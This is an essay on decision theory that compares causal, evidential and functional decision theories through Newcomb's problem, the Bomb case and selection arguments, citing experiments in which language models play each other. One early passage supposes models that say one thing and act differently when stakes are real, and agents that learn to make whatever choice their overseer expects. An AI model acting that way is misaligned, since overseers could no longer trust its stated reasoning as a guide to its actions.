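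The researchers then measured how alike these five models really were and had them play each other. When the similarity scores came from agreement on moral questions or personality tests, the models earned about 72 per cent of the extra payoff they would have got by always cooperating. When the scores came from a very hard exam, on which the models' answers differed a lot, they almost always defected. Kundu and colleagues also cite an experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told models whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on whether the models expected the other player to reason as they did, not on whether it was the same model.

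### Why a model's answer is weak evidence

These results are weak evidence of what training would produce by itself. Philosophers have been publishing on Newcomb's problem since 1969, so language models' training data probably includes many arguments about it. A model that one-boxes may be repeating a conclusion from that data. If evolution or reinforcement learning produced one-boxers that had never encountered the debate, that would be much better evidence about what optimisation favours.

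Developers also train models to give answers that people or other models rate highly. A cooperative answer may score well because it sounds decent. This wouldn't explain why the same models defected when Kundu and colleagues left out the similarity score, but raters might also reward reasoning that sounds sophisticated. If so, the model would learn its raters' views about decision theory. Similarly, an agent whose overseer sees only its choice learns to make the choice the overseer thinks it should.

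A model may also act differently when a prediction matters than its written answers suggest. A value learner facing a predictor that reads its policy might learn to take both boxes, even if the same system defended one-boxing convincingly whenever asked. In the games between models, each model's score depended on the other's actions, but no predictor examined a model and then acted on a forecast. None of these studies shows what a model would do when facing such a predictor with something at stake.

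Developers could build such a test, since they can copy a model. They could show the copy the boxes, fill the opaque box if it one-boxes, and then let the original choose. But their choices could match often even if they were independent. Suppose the copy and the original each choose at random, with a 90 per cent chance of one-boxing. Their choices will match 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of the time, so the copy looks like a good predictor. Yet the box is full 90 per cent of the time whichever choice the original makes, so an EDT agent who knew her own probabilities would take both boxes, as she would against a predictor who reads only her policy. If the model instead always gives the same answer to the same question, the copy predicts it perfectly, and EDT recommends one-boxing.

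### What one choice leaves open

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) shows how to state exactly what we would need to know about an agent. In an ordinary causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds, for each variable, a node for whatever determines it. For an agent's choice, this node is her decision rule, which sets what she does in each situation. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the agent's rule to her choice and, through the predictor's method, to the prediction. The choice and the prediction determine her payoff.

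Each theory uses this graph differently:

- Under EDT, the agent supposes that she learns her choice. This tells her something about her rule, and so about the prediction.
- Under CDT, she supposes that something sets her choice from outside. This cuts the arrow from her rule to her choice, so the choice tells her nothing about the prediction.
- Under FDT, she supposes that something sets her rule, which changes both the choice and the prediction.

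In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, the theories also need different graphs. Under what MacDermott and colleagues call the physical notion of causality, changing your rule means changing what happens in your own head or computer, so your twin's rule stays the same. FDT uses a logical notion, where changing your rule means changing what the shared code produces everywhere, including in your twin.

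An agent can calculate what follows from a choice evidentially, causally or functionally. In each case she can either take her observations into account and choose an act, or set them aside and choose a whole rule, which makes six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Prisoner's dilemma against a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two-box | Two-box | Defect |
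| EDT | Two boxes only if the predictor is poor; otherwise one-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| FDT that uses observations | One-box | Two-box | Cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | One-box | One-box | Defect |
| Updateless EDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |
| FDT | One-box | One-box | Cooperate |

If the predictor is reliable, someone who one-boxes in the original problem might be following any of these theories except CDT. All three choices together still don't distinguish updateless EDT from FDT, or ordinary EDT from the version of FDT that uses observations. The last two probably disagree about the share-trading AI. Under EDT, it pays the 100 million dollars even though this does nothing to prevent a scandal.

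The table also applies only if the agent draws the graph correctly and cares only about the payoffs. If she thinks her choice affects the prediction, or would be ashamed to take both boxes, she might one-box under CDT. To tell which theory an agent follows, we need to know what she wants and how she thinks the choice, prediction and payoffs depend on one another. We also need to know whether she is evaluating single acts or whole rules, and whether her answer changes when the problem does, as an EDT agent's would but a habitual one-boxer's wouldn't.

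EDT and CDT agents would also rely on different data, which suggests another test. Suppose we show an agent two sets of records from Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. In the first set, people chose for themselves, and one-boxers averaged 990,000 dollars while two-boxers averaged 11,000. In the second, a coin toss that the predictor couldn't foresee determined each person's choice, and two-boxers averaged 1,000 dollars more than one-boxers. When choosing freely, an EDT agent would rely on the first set, because it shows what usually goes with each choice, while a CDT agent would rely on the second, because it shows what each choice causes.

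MacDermott and colleagues point out that no such experiment can be run for FDT, since nobody yet knows how to discover what depends on a decision function's output. Updateless EDT needs only records of which rules agents followed and how well those agents did. It seems to differ from FDT only in cases such as the smoking lesion, which many philosophers consider badly defined. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT for analysing the incentives of machine-learning systems.

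## Does success under selection show how one should choose?

Natural selection favours one-boxers if the predictor can read individuals, and a learner that compares whole policies also ends up taking one box. Someone could accept both results and still take both boxes, since they are only about which agents prosper. To reach a conclusion about rationality, we need an argument like this:

1. Agents who one-box end up with more money than agents who two-box.
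2. These agents want money.
3. An agent chooses rationally if she chooses in the way that, on average, gets people the most of what they want.
4. So it is rational to one-box.

Selection models can support the first step, but only for some predictors. The second step is true by stipulation in Newcomb's problem but can easily fail in nature, because selection favours whatever leaves the most offspring and an animal may want something else. The third step, which connects success with rationality, needs a separate argument. Philosophers who accept such a premise hold success-first decision theories.

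### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Suppose Ann one-boxes and Bea two-boxes every month for a year, and the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. Ann can expect to make about 11.9 million dollars and Bea 132,000. Ann asks why Bea ends up so much poorer if two-boxing is the rational choice.

Bea can answer that the predictor offered them different sums:

| | Average sum in the two boxes | Average sum taken |
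|---|---|---|
| Ann | 991,000 | 990,000 |
| Bea | 11,000 | 11,000 |

Each month Ann finds, on average, 980,000 dollars more than Bea does, and leaves 1,000 behind. Whenever their opaque boxes hold the same amount, Bea does better. Bea thinks a fair test of their choices would compare only those months, since we wouldn't compare two anglers by their catches if one had been fishing in an empty lake.

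Gibbard and Harper gave this kind of reply in 1978, and Lewis agreed with them. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, takes them to mean that the predictor rewards people for an act she expects of them, and that this act happens to be irrational. He thinks the cruder claim people sometimes attribute to them, that she rewards irrationality itself, is false because she pays anyone she expects to one-box, whatever their reasons.

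The philosopher James Joyce retells Newcomb's problem without boxes. A rich psychologist stops you on your way to the bank and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday he paid a million dollars into your account if he predicted that you would refuse. Joyce's causal decision theorist takes the bill. When someone asks why she isn't rich, she replies that she isn't the type of person the psychologist expects to refuse, so a thousand dollars was the most she could get. She can envy the people he expects to refuse without thinking that she should have refused.

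Ann will say that Bea found so little money because of how she chooses. Bea can agree that her disposition led the predictor to leave the box empty, but reply that taking one box on the day wouldn't have filled it. This is the disagreement they started with. *Richness and rationality* (2018) likewise defends the view that the taunt fails to resolve the debate about CDT.

The taunt also applies to EDT. In the transparent Newcomb problem, EDT agents take both boxes and end up much poorer than people who would leave the thousand. Anyone who thinks the richest agents are the most rational therefore needs a theory other than EDT.

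### Testing theories like medicines

Greene wants to test decision theories much as pharmacologists test drugs. A pharmacologist gives a drug to some patients and not to others, keeps everything else the same, and records what happens to the disease. A decision theorist can vary something about how people choose and see how much they get of whatever they value. Thought experiments are enough for this, because the description of a problem usually determines the results. Greene judges theories by these results and looks for axioms afterwards.

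Greene takes this attitude from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either answer, so it implies that they should pick at random, and they would then match half the time. But a large majority of people say heads. If 80 per cent do, two strangers will match 68 per cent of the time. Schelling thought the best available rule for such a game is rational, whatever its rationale.

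A decision theorist can vary either the act or the theory in Joyce's story. If she varies the act, she must hold fixed everything it doesn't cause, including last week's deposit, so people who take the bill end up 1,000 dollars richer than if they had refused. To vary the theory, she would give some people a theory that recommends refusing and others one that recommends accepting, before the psychologist makes his predictions. The theory she gives them then affects the deposit, and the people who refuse mostly get a million.

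Both experiments measure causal effects, and Ann and Bea can agree about both results. Greene therefore thinks that people who care about causal effects can agree about expected utility and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because they disagree about whether to test acts or theories. EDT relies instead on observing people who choose freely. If these people can see into the boxes, the researcher has to compare those who saw the same thing.

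| What the researcher does | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb, both boxes full | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varies the act | Take both | Take both | Smoke |
| Varies the decision theory | Take one | Leave the 1,000 dollars | Smoke |
| Only observes | Take one | Take both | Do not smoke |

Neither a person's act nor her decision theory affects whether she has the lesion, so both causal experiments favour smoking.

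Greene's main reason for testing theories is that it would be odd if rationality were a handicap. False beliefs, weak abilities and bad luck can stop someone from getting what she wants. Among people who are alike in these respects, we might expect those who do best to be the most rational. Gauthier similarly held that a disposition to choose is rational if and only if the agent can expect it to bring her at least as much utility as any alternative disposition. The philosopher Christopher Meacham offers a weaker principle, that we have some initial reason to favour a theory if we expect its users to be richer in general.

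Greene is right that the predictor doesn't reward irrationality, but the comparison with medicine doesn't show that we should test theories. A medical researcher varies the pill to find out whether it will help a patient tonight, but to find out whether a hospital should have a policy of prescribing it, she varies the policy and also counts any changes in who comes to the hospital. Bea is standing in front of the boxes and wants to know what to take, so she can say that her question is like the one about the pill. Greene's analogy explains clearly what they disagree about, but he still assumes that rationality shouldn't be a handicap, which Bea rejects when somebody hands out money according to predictions.

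### What if the agent is mistaken?

Experiments measure what happens, but we usually judge a choice by what the agent believed. In describing Newcomb's problem, Nozick originally specified only that you have enormous confidence in the predictor. If she in fact tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the box, one-boxers will average 500,000 dollars and two-boxers 501,000. But we can't judge from those averages whether someone who reasonably trusted the predictor chose well.

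Greene considers this the largest obstacle to his approach. He calls his solution an experimental resolution. We first write down everything in the agent's view of her situation that matters to the decision, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what depends on what. We then imagine a situation in which the real chances match her probabilities, and work out how well different choosers would do there on average. If she is 99 per cent confident in the predictor, we imagine one who is right 99 per cent of the time. Greene points out that people already do this without noticing whenever they say that one-boxers end up richer.

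He also assumes that the agent has unlimited time and ability to calculate, and he excludes problems in which the reward depends on the agent's theory itself. If a demon killed everybody who followed CDT, their deaths would not be evidence against CDT, just as patients' poor results on a flu drug would not be evidence against the drug if someone had poisoned them all.

Experiments may not be able to resolve some problems. In Death in Damascus, a causal decision theorist's beliefs about the effects of each act keep changing as she deliberates, so there is no settled situation in which to test the acts. Greene replies that this needn't affect our view of the problems that experiments can resolve. Similarly, we may need a special rule for choosing when we don't know the probabilities, but we don't use it when we do.

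This is a good answer to the worry about mistaken agents, but it separates Greene's kind of success from success under selection. Suppose everyone in a population believes that the predictor reads each individual, when she really knows only the population's average. One-boxers would do better if that belief were true, but two-boxers actually do better and will spread. Selection depends on the real predictor, so it can favour people whose choices make no sense given what they believe.

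### Which theory would you want your daughter to follow?

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT is that its followers get more of what they want. They say that anyone should therefore be pleased to hear that a beloved daughter follows FDT, and that it would be strange if some other theory were correct and loving parents had to hide the textbooks about it. They restrict the claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the problem at hand.

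In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that the theory he would want his daughter to follow depends on what the world is like and how much he knows. If she might have a gene that causes cancer, he would hope that she follows EDT, since her abstaining from smoking would be good news. If he knew that she didn't have the gene, he would hope that she follows CDT and enjoys smoking. In a world where people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want her to follow any other theory. The procedure that would serve her best in everyday life is probably a collection of rough rules, since nobody can carry out the calculations of any of these theories all day.

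MacAskill proposes applying CDT to everything we might evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. A cooperative character may then be the right one to have if other people can recognise it, even though defecting is still the right act. Yudkowsky and Soares can't easily reject this view by pointing out that cooperative people prosper, because it already implies that we should want to be such people.

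Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that success depends on how we measure it. In his example, someone will ruin you unless you pay her one dollar. She is extremely good at predicting who would refuse and seldom threatens such people, and you will never face anything similar again. Under FDT you refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. Among people who are being blackmailed, CDT agents do far better, since they lose a dollar and FDT agents are ruined. FDT agents do better only if we also count how seldom they are blackmailed.

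Under FDT, you refuse to pay a blackmailer only if she is extremely good at predicting whether you will pay. Suppose she demands one dollar, ruin would cost you a million dollars, and she is right 99 per cent of the time about both payers and refusers. A policy of paying then costs 99 cents on average and a policy of refusing costs 10,000 dollars, so under FDT you pay. With these stakes, you refuse only if she makes fewer than about one mistake in a million.

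A reader of Schwarz's post replied that the situations in which FDT agents do worse are by construction very rare, so FDT still does better overall. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better as a population. But he would rather compare the theories' results across a wide range of problems, however the agents came to face them. He admits he can't prove that his test is better.

He also doubts that anyone can define "fair" without favouring one side. A causal decision theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which she can't control. Greene's condition that rewards mustn't depend on the agent's theory is clearer, and it counts Newcomb's problem as fair. But even if everyone agreed on which problems are fair, we would need to decide whether to compare people in the same situation or take into account how they got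 there.

MacAskill also argues that FDT often wouldn't bring its followers the million. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. She has no model of your reasoning, so under FDT you would presumably take both boxes. He thinks this removes much of the reason for FDT, since the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor makes her forecasts. This objection seems weaker than his others. If you know you are Scottish, you already know everything the predictor used, so even under EDT your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. Scots find the million more often than the English, but among Scots, two-boxers find it as often as one-boxers.

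He has a more basic worry about what it means for you and the predictor to run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. If the sign means the same there as here, the calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign. If it means the opposite, the calculator does what ours does. Nothing inside the machine seems to determine which description is right. Demski replied that this kind of indeterminacy is a problem for other decision theories too. But it affects FDT more directly, since whether you should one-box may depend on whether your algorithm and the predictor's are the same.

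### A bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection is a case he calls Bomb. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs 100 dollars to take. The left-hand box is free but contains a live bomb, and if you take that box you will slowly burn to death. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which box you would take. She put the bomb in the left-hand box only if she predicted that you would take the right-hand one, and she left a note telling you that she predicted this. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will predict your choices again.

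Under CDT and EDT, you pay the 100 dollars. Under FDT, you go left and take the bomb, because if your decision function returned "left", it would almost certainly have returned "left" in the simulation too, and there would be no bomb. MacAskill thinks this violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that if you know for certain what each option will bring you, you should take the one that brings you most. This constraint is close to Garfinkel's principle that you shouldn't make things definitely worse.

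His description leaves it unclear what the simulated version of you sees. If she sees an empty box, she will take it whatever you would do about a bomb, so paying the 100 dollars does not affect the prediction. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* removes this ambiguity by making the prediction about what you would do on seeing the bomb. Under FDT, you still take the left-hand box.

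Demski defends UDT's version of this choice in a comment on MacAskill's critique. Under the problem's stated probabilities, someone who would take the left-hand box has almost no chance of ever finding a bomb there. UDT judges policies by the agent's prior, the probabilities she has before she sees anything, so it favours taking the left-hand box unless burning to death is at least as bad for her as losing about a hundred trillion trillion dollars. Demski thinks anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and that we should then judge agents by how well they deal with the whole set-up, including the situations they avoid.

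MacAskill had objected to an earlier version of this idea with an example about sandwiches. Suppose you thought you preferred avocado to hummus, but then tried both and found that you prefer hummus. MacAskill argues that if you go by your prior, you will order avocado. Demski answers that a policy can depend on what you learn. If you were 60 per cent confident that you would like avocado better, always ordering avocado had a 60 per cent chance of getting you the sandwich you prefer, while ordering whichever you turned out to like better was certain to get you that sandwich. Judged by your prior, the best policy was therefore to order hummus if you learned that you preferred it. Here, following the best policy and acting on what you have learned lead to the same order. They conflict in Bomb only because somebody acted on a prediction of your policy.

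Judged by its results, taking the left-hand box is about as successful as a policy can be, so selection would strongly favour people who take it. If all eight billion people alive today faced the problem once a day for as long as the universe has existed, and would all take the left-hand box even if they saw the bomb in it, the chance that anyone ever burned would be only about 4 per cent. People who would take the right-hand box would pay 100 dollars nearly every day.

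Demski thinks the person who finds the bomb has lost a bet at very good odds. But a gambler can't withdraw a bet she has lost, while the person facing the bomb can still pay 100 dollars and live. A supporter of UDT will answer that if people like her paid, the predictor would nearly always have given them a bomb. This is true, but it doesn't help her now, since she is the last person alive. Most readers will probably agree with MacAskill about this case. If they do, they reject the third step of the argument for one-boxing, at least in its general form, because here the most successful way of choosing leads to an irrational act.

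### What counts as doing better?

In *Winning isn't enough*, Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) make a more general objection. In their work on AI safety, they often hear that we can choose between decision theories by seeing which one wins. They distinguish several things this might mean and argue that none of them settles how to choose.

Success under selection might mean never following a plan that is certain to leave you worse off than some alternative. But very different decision procedures meet this condition. Avoiding certain losses shows only that you act as if you had some set of probabilities and utilities, and these may have little to do with what you actually believe.

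It might instead mean doing well in the long run. Some methods come close to the best possible results if you can keep trying things and observing what happens. Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly interested in decisions that could affect the distant future, where we may get only one attempt and can't observe most of the results. Newcomb's original problem is also a single choice.

People also recommend methods that have worked in the past, but a method's record is useful only if the process that made it succeed is still operating, and the record alone can't show that. The same is true of success under selection. Suppose your ancestors grew rich by one-boxing with predictors who read individuals. Their success gives you no reason to one-box with a predictor who knows only the average. To tell which kind of predictor you have met, you need beliefs about predictors as well as your ancestors'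 record.

Finally, a theory may seem to win because it gives the answers we already find right. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we have to appeal to principles we accept for reasons other than their results, such as Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses. Some readers objected that hardly anyone thinks avoiding certain losses is enough to guide action. Another reader defended talk of winning in cases like the transparent problem, where people who would take both boxes hardly ever see the million. On this view, an option can look dominated and still win, because being ready to choose it affects which situations you meet. Bea can agree with this too and still take both boxes.

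DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, criticises people on all sides of the debate for starting from a strong feeling about what to do in some case and then looking for a theory that agrees with it. He compares them to a clever friend who plays a dice game at a casino because it seems obvious that she should, and then adjusts her probabilities until playing looks profitable. Saying that you should do something means that you have good enough reasons to do it, and a feeling that you should do it isn't one of those reasons. DiGiovanni would use such feelings only to discover possible reasons, and then ask how convincing those reasons are in themselves.

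This counts against adopting FDT merely because we like its answers in the transparent problem or the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, and against rejecting it merely because taking the bomb seems crazy. MacAskill does offer a reason, Guaranteed Payoffs, and Demski offers one on the other side, that we should follow the policy with the best prospects. Many philosophers would still give some weight to the verdict itself, since a very strong feeling about a case might reflect a good reason that nobody has yet put into words. DiGiovanni answers that we have no record of such feelings being reliable after people have thought hard about a case. He may be too strict, because it is hard to judge a principle without thinking about what it implies, and Guaranteed Payoffs looks most convincing when we imagine the bomb.

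### Evolution as a predictor

Success under selection does not always show how one should choose. People who have many children leave more descendants than people who have none, but this gives a woman who doesn't want children no reason to have them. The inference from success to rationality fails here because success under selection is measured in offspring, and she wants something else.

The case is harder to dismiss if we treat evolution as a predictor. Almost everyone's ancestors had inherited tendencies that led them to reproduce. We could say that evolution predicted you would do the same, and filled the box by bringing you into existence. Suppose you are glad to be alive but would be happier without children. Your situation resembles the transparent Newcomb problem. Your existence is like the million you can already see, and having children is like leaving the thousand behind. If you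 would leave the thousand, it may seem that you should also have children.

Under CDT you don't have children, because nothing you do now can affect whether you were born. Under EDT you don't either, because you already know that you exist. You would still one-box in Newcomb's original problem under EDT.

FDT is less straightforward. Schwarz describes someone who knows that having children would make her miserable, but who believes that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she might never have been born. Suppose her life is worth 1,000,000 without children and 600,000 with them, and never existing is worth zero. Let r be the probability that she wouldn't have existed if their shared decision function had returned "no children". Having children is then worth 600,000 and having none is worth (1 − r) × 1,000,000, so FDT recommends having them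 if r is above 0.4. If having children lowered the value of her life by only 1,000, any r above 0.001 would be enough.

Most people's ancestors weren't like this father. A decision function takes in an agent's goals, and most of our ancestors probably either wanted children or had them without much deliberation. The function's output for someone who doesn't want children therefore has no bearing on whether they had children. Like the smoking lesion, an inherited fondness for babies isn't a model of your reasoning. So supporters of FDT can usually remain childless and still one-box, but only if they are confident that r is small. In Schwarz's case, they have to accept having children and being miserable.

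Schwarz's case also shows that agents can succeed under selection while having worse lives. Imagine a family that follows FDT for ten generations, with one child in each generation and a life worth 600,000 for every member. A CDT agent who faced the same choice would have a life worth 1,000,000 and leave no descendants. Selection favours the family, but Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which its members do better than CDT agents. They might answer that without FDT most of them wouldn't have lived at all. Whether that makes FDT more successful depends on whether we compare only the lives people actually have or also count the people who would never have been born.

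Greene has a simpler answer. An experiment on decision theories has to begin when the agent can first adopt one, because her theory can't have any effects before then. If a prediction was made before she was born, no theory she adopts can have influenced it. Comparing agents in such a problem tests whatever produced them, which he calls the "agent generator", rather than how rationally they choose. So his view gives her no reason to have children for evolution's sake.

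Greene has to accept the same conclusion about money. Suppose a predictor reads people's genomes before they are born, identifies those who will inherit a tendency to one-box, and sets aside a million dollars for each of them. One-boxers will spread, just as they do when the predictor examines adults. But by Greene's test, a person who faces the boxes years later has no reason to leave the thousand dollars behind, since the predictor acted before she could adopt any theory. Natural selection works on inherited tendencies, so it often tests the generator in this way. Its results could guide a designer of agents who could still influence the prediction, but they wouldn't show the agents which boxes to take.
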